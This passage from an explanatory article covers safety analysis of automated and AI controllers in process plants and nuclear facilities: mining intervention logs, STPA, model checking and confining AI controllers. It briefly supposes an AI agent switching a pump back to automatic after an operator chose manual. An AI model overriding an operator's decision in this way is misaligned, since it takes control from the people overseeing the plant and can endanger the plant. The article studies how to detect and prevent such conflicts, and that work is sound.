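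Their overall grades would not be suitable for a validation. Participants counted as "optimal" if they were among the fastest quarter to recover from the fault, so some would have earned that grade even if everyone had been dangerously slow. Their scale of consequences is more useful for safety because it is absolute. For the two faults involving a storage tank, it ranges from a safe outcome to the tank imploding.

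### Learning from logged interventions

Amazu and colleagues chose measures that a real plant could collect without attaching sensors to its operators, such as the time from a fault until somebody switched the affected valve to manual. They found that some of these measures helped predict whether a person would deal with an alarm successfully. Plants already record manual interventions, but Amazu and colleagues say companies rarely analyse them. They also say one gas producer's records were hard to use because of how the company had kept them.

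The analysis comes too late to protect the first users, but it can find conflicts that earlier methods missed. It requires the time of each intervention, who or what made it, the mode before and after, and the commands from both the operator and the controller. An analyst can then look for an operator's change that the controller reverses within minutes, or for a controller that operators switch to manual 40 times a month but whose neighbours they rarely adjust. This search is simpler than Wen and Khan's distance measure. The pump's flaw would appear as a change to automatic with no operator's name, followed by an entry that made sense only in manual.

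Logs also have gaps. An operator who wrongly trusts the automation does nothing, so the log has no entry. Near misses that an operator resolved by telephone are missing too. Frequent interventions can mean that a controller is badly tuned or that operators do not understand it, and the analyst has to ask the operators which is true.

### When the automation has no list of modes

A learned controller may have no modes that anyone can write down, and a language-model agent may put together commands that no one expected. STPA still works fairly well for these systems because, in its third step, analysts examine what a command would do to the process, whatever produced it. The two-pump table is the same whether the agent is a neural network or a timer. For an agent that writes its own commands, analysts can list effects, such as "cooling stops", instead of commands. These systems cause the most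 difficulty in the fourth step, when analysts ask why the agent might stop pump B. They can list causes such as unusual readings or a misread instruction, but they can't be sure that the list is complete.

Model checking can assume that the trained agent could take any permitted action at any moment. If the agent is allowed to select the pump's mode, the search finds a mismatch in two events, when the operator selects manual and the agent then selects automatic. If the rules stop the agent from changing a mode that an operator has chosen, this sequence is ruled out, however the agent was trained. The proof then concerns the rule and holds only if separate equipment enforces it. It doesn't show whether the agent runs the pump well. A Petri net can treat the agent in the same way, counting every action it can take unseen as a hidden transition.

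The main advantage of simulator trials is that they can use the real model. But a language model may respond differently to the same scenario on another day, and a new version may behave differently throughout. Good results from six crews using last year's version are therefore weak evidence about this year's. Log analysis does not depend on how the automation works, as long as the agent has its own identity in the log.

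### Proposals for AI in nuclear plants

In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper for a risk analysis conference, Bye (2026) of the Norwegian research institute IFE brings together several proposals for using AI. He starts with confinement, which means giving an AI controller only a few inputs and outputs so that engineers can test it for its intended use and limit the harm it can do. His example is a learned controller that held the level of a tank at a chemical plant where a conventional controller could not be used. He says it worked perfectly once trained, but he gives no figures, and it is a single case described at an earlier conference. He also asks how anyone can be sure that a system is confined, since hidden links between systems may remain.

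He would then have conventional safety systems to deal with the controller's failures. The safety claim, the formal argument that the plant is safe enough, could rest on those systems and not on the AI. Long experience with ordinary controllers and protection systems supports this more strongly than any trial of AI does. The AI's quality still matters, because a worse controller makes the plant need its protection system more often. Suppose a protection system fails once in every 10,000 times the plant needs it. If a controller causes that need once in ten years, the two fail together about once in 100,000 years. If an AI controller causes it ten times a year, they fail together about once in 1,000 years.

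Bye trusts language models less than learned controllers because they can hallucinate, giving false answers that look sound. He writes that an AI engineer may be pleased with 94 per cent correct answers, but nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. He concludes that AI must not act on safety systems or in the control loop without human oversight, and that designers should first test people and AI together in simulated conditions. His paper is an argument and includes no trials.

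Engineers could do much of that testing on a digital twin, a simulation kept matched to a particular plant. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a controller fails less than once in a million tries, they would need about three million tests without a failure. If each test covers ten minutes of plant time and the twin runs 100 times faster than the plant, a hundred computers could finish in about two days. The result would apply to the real plant only as far as the twin behaves like it, including when valves stick and gauges drift. Tests of conflicts between people and the AI need human operators working in real time, so the number of crews would still limit how many of those tests can be run.
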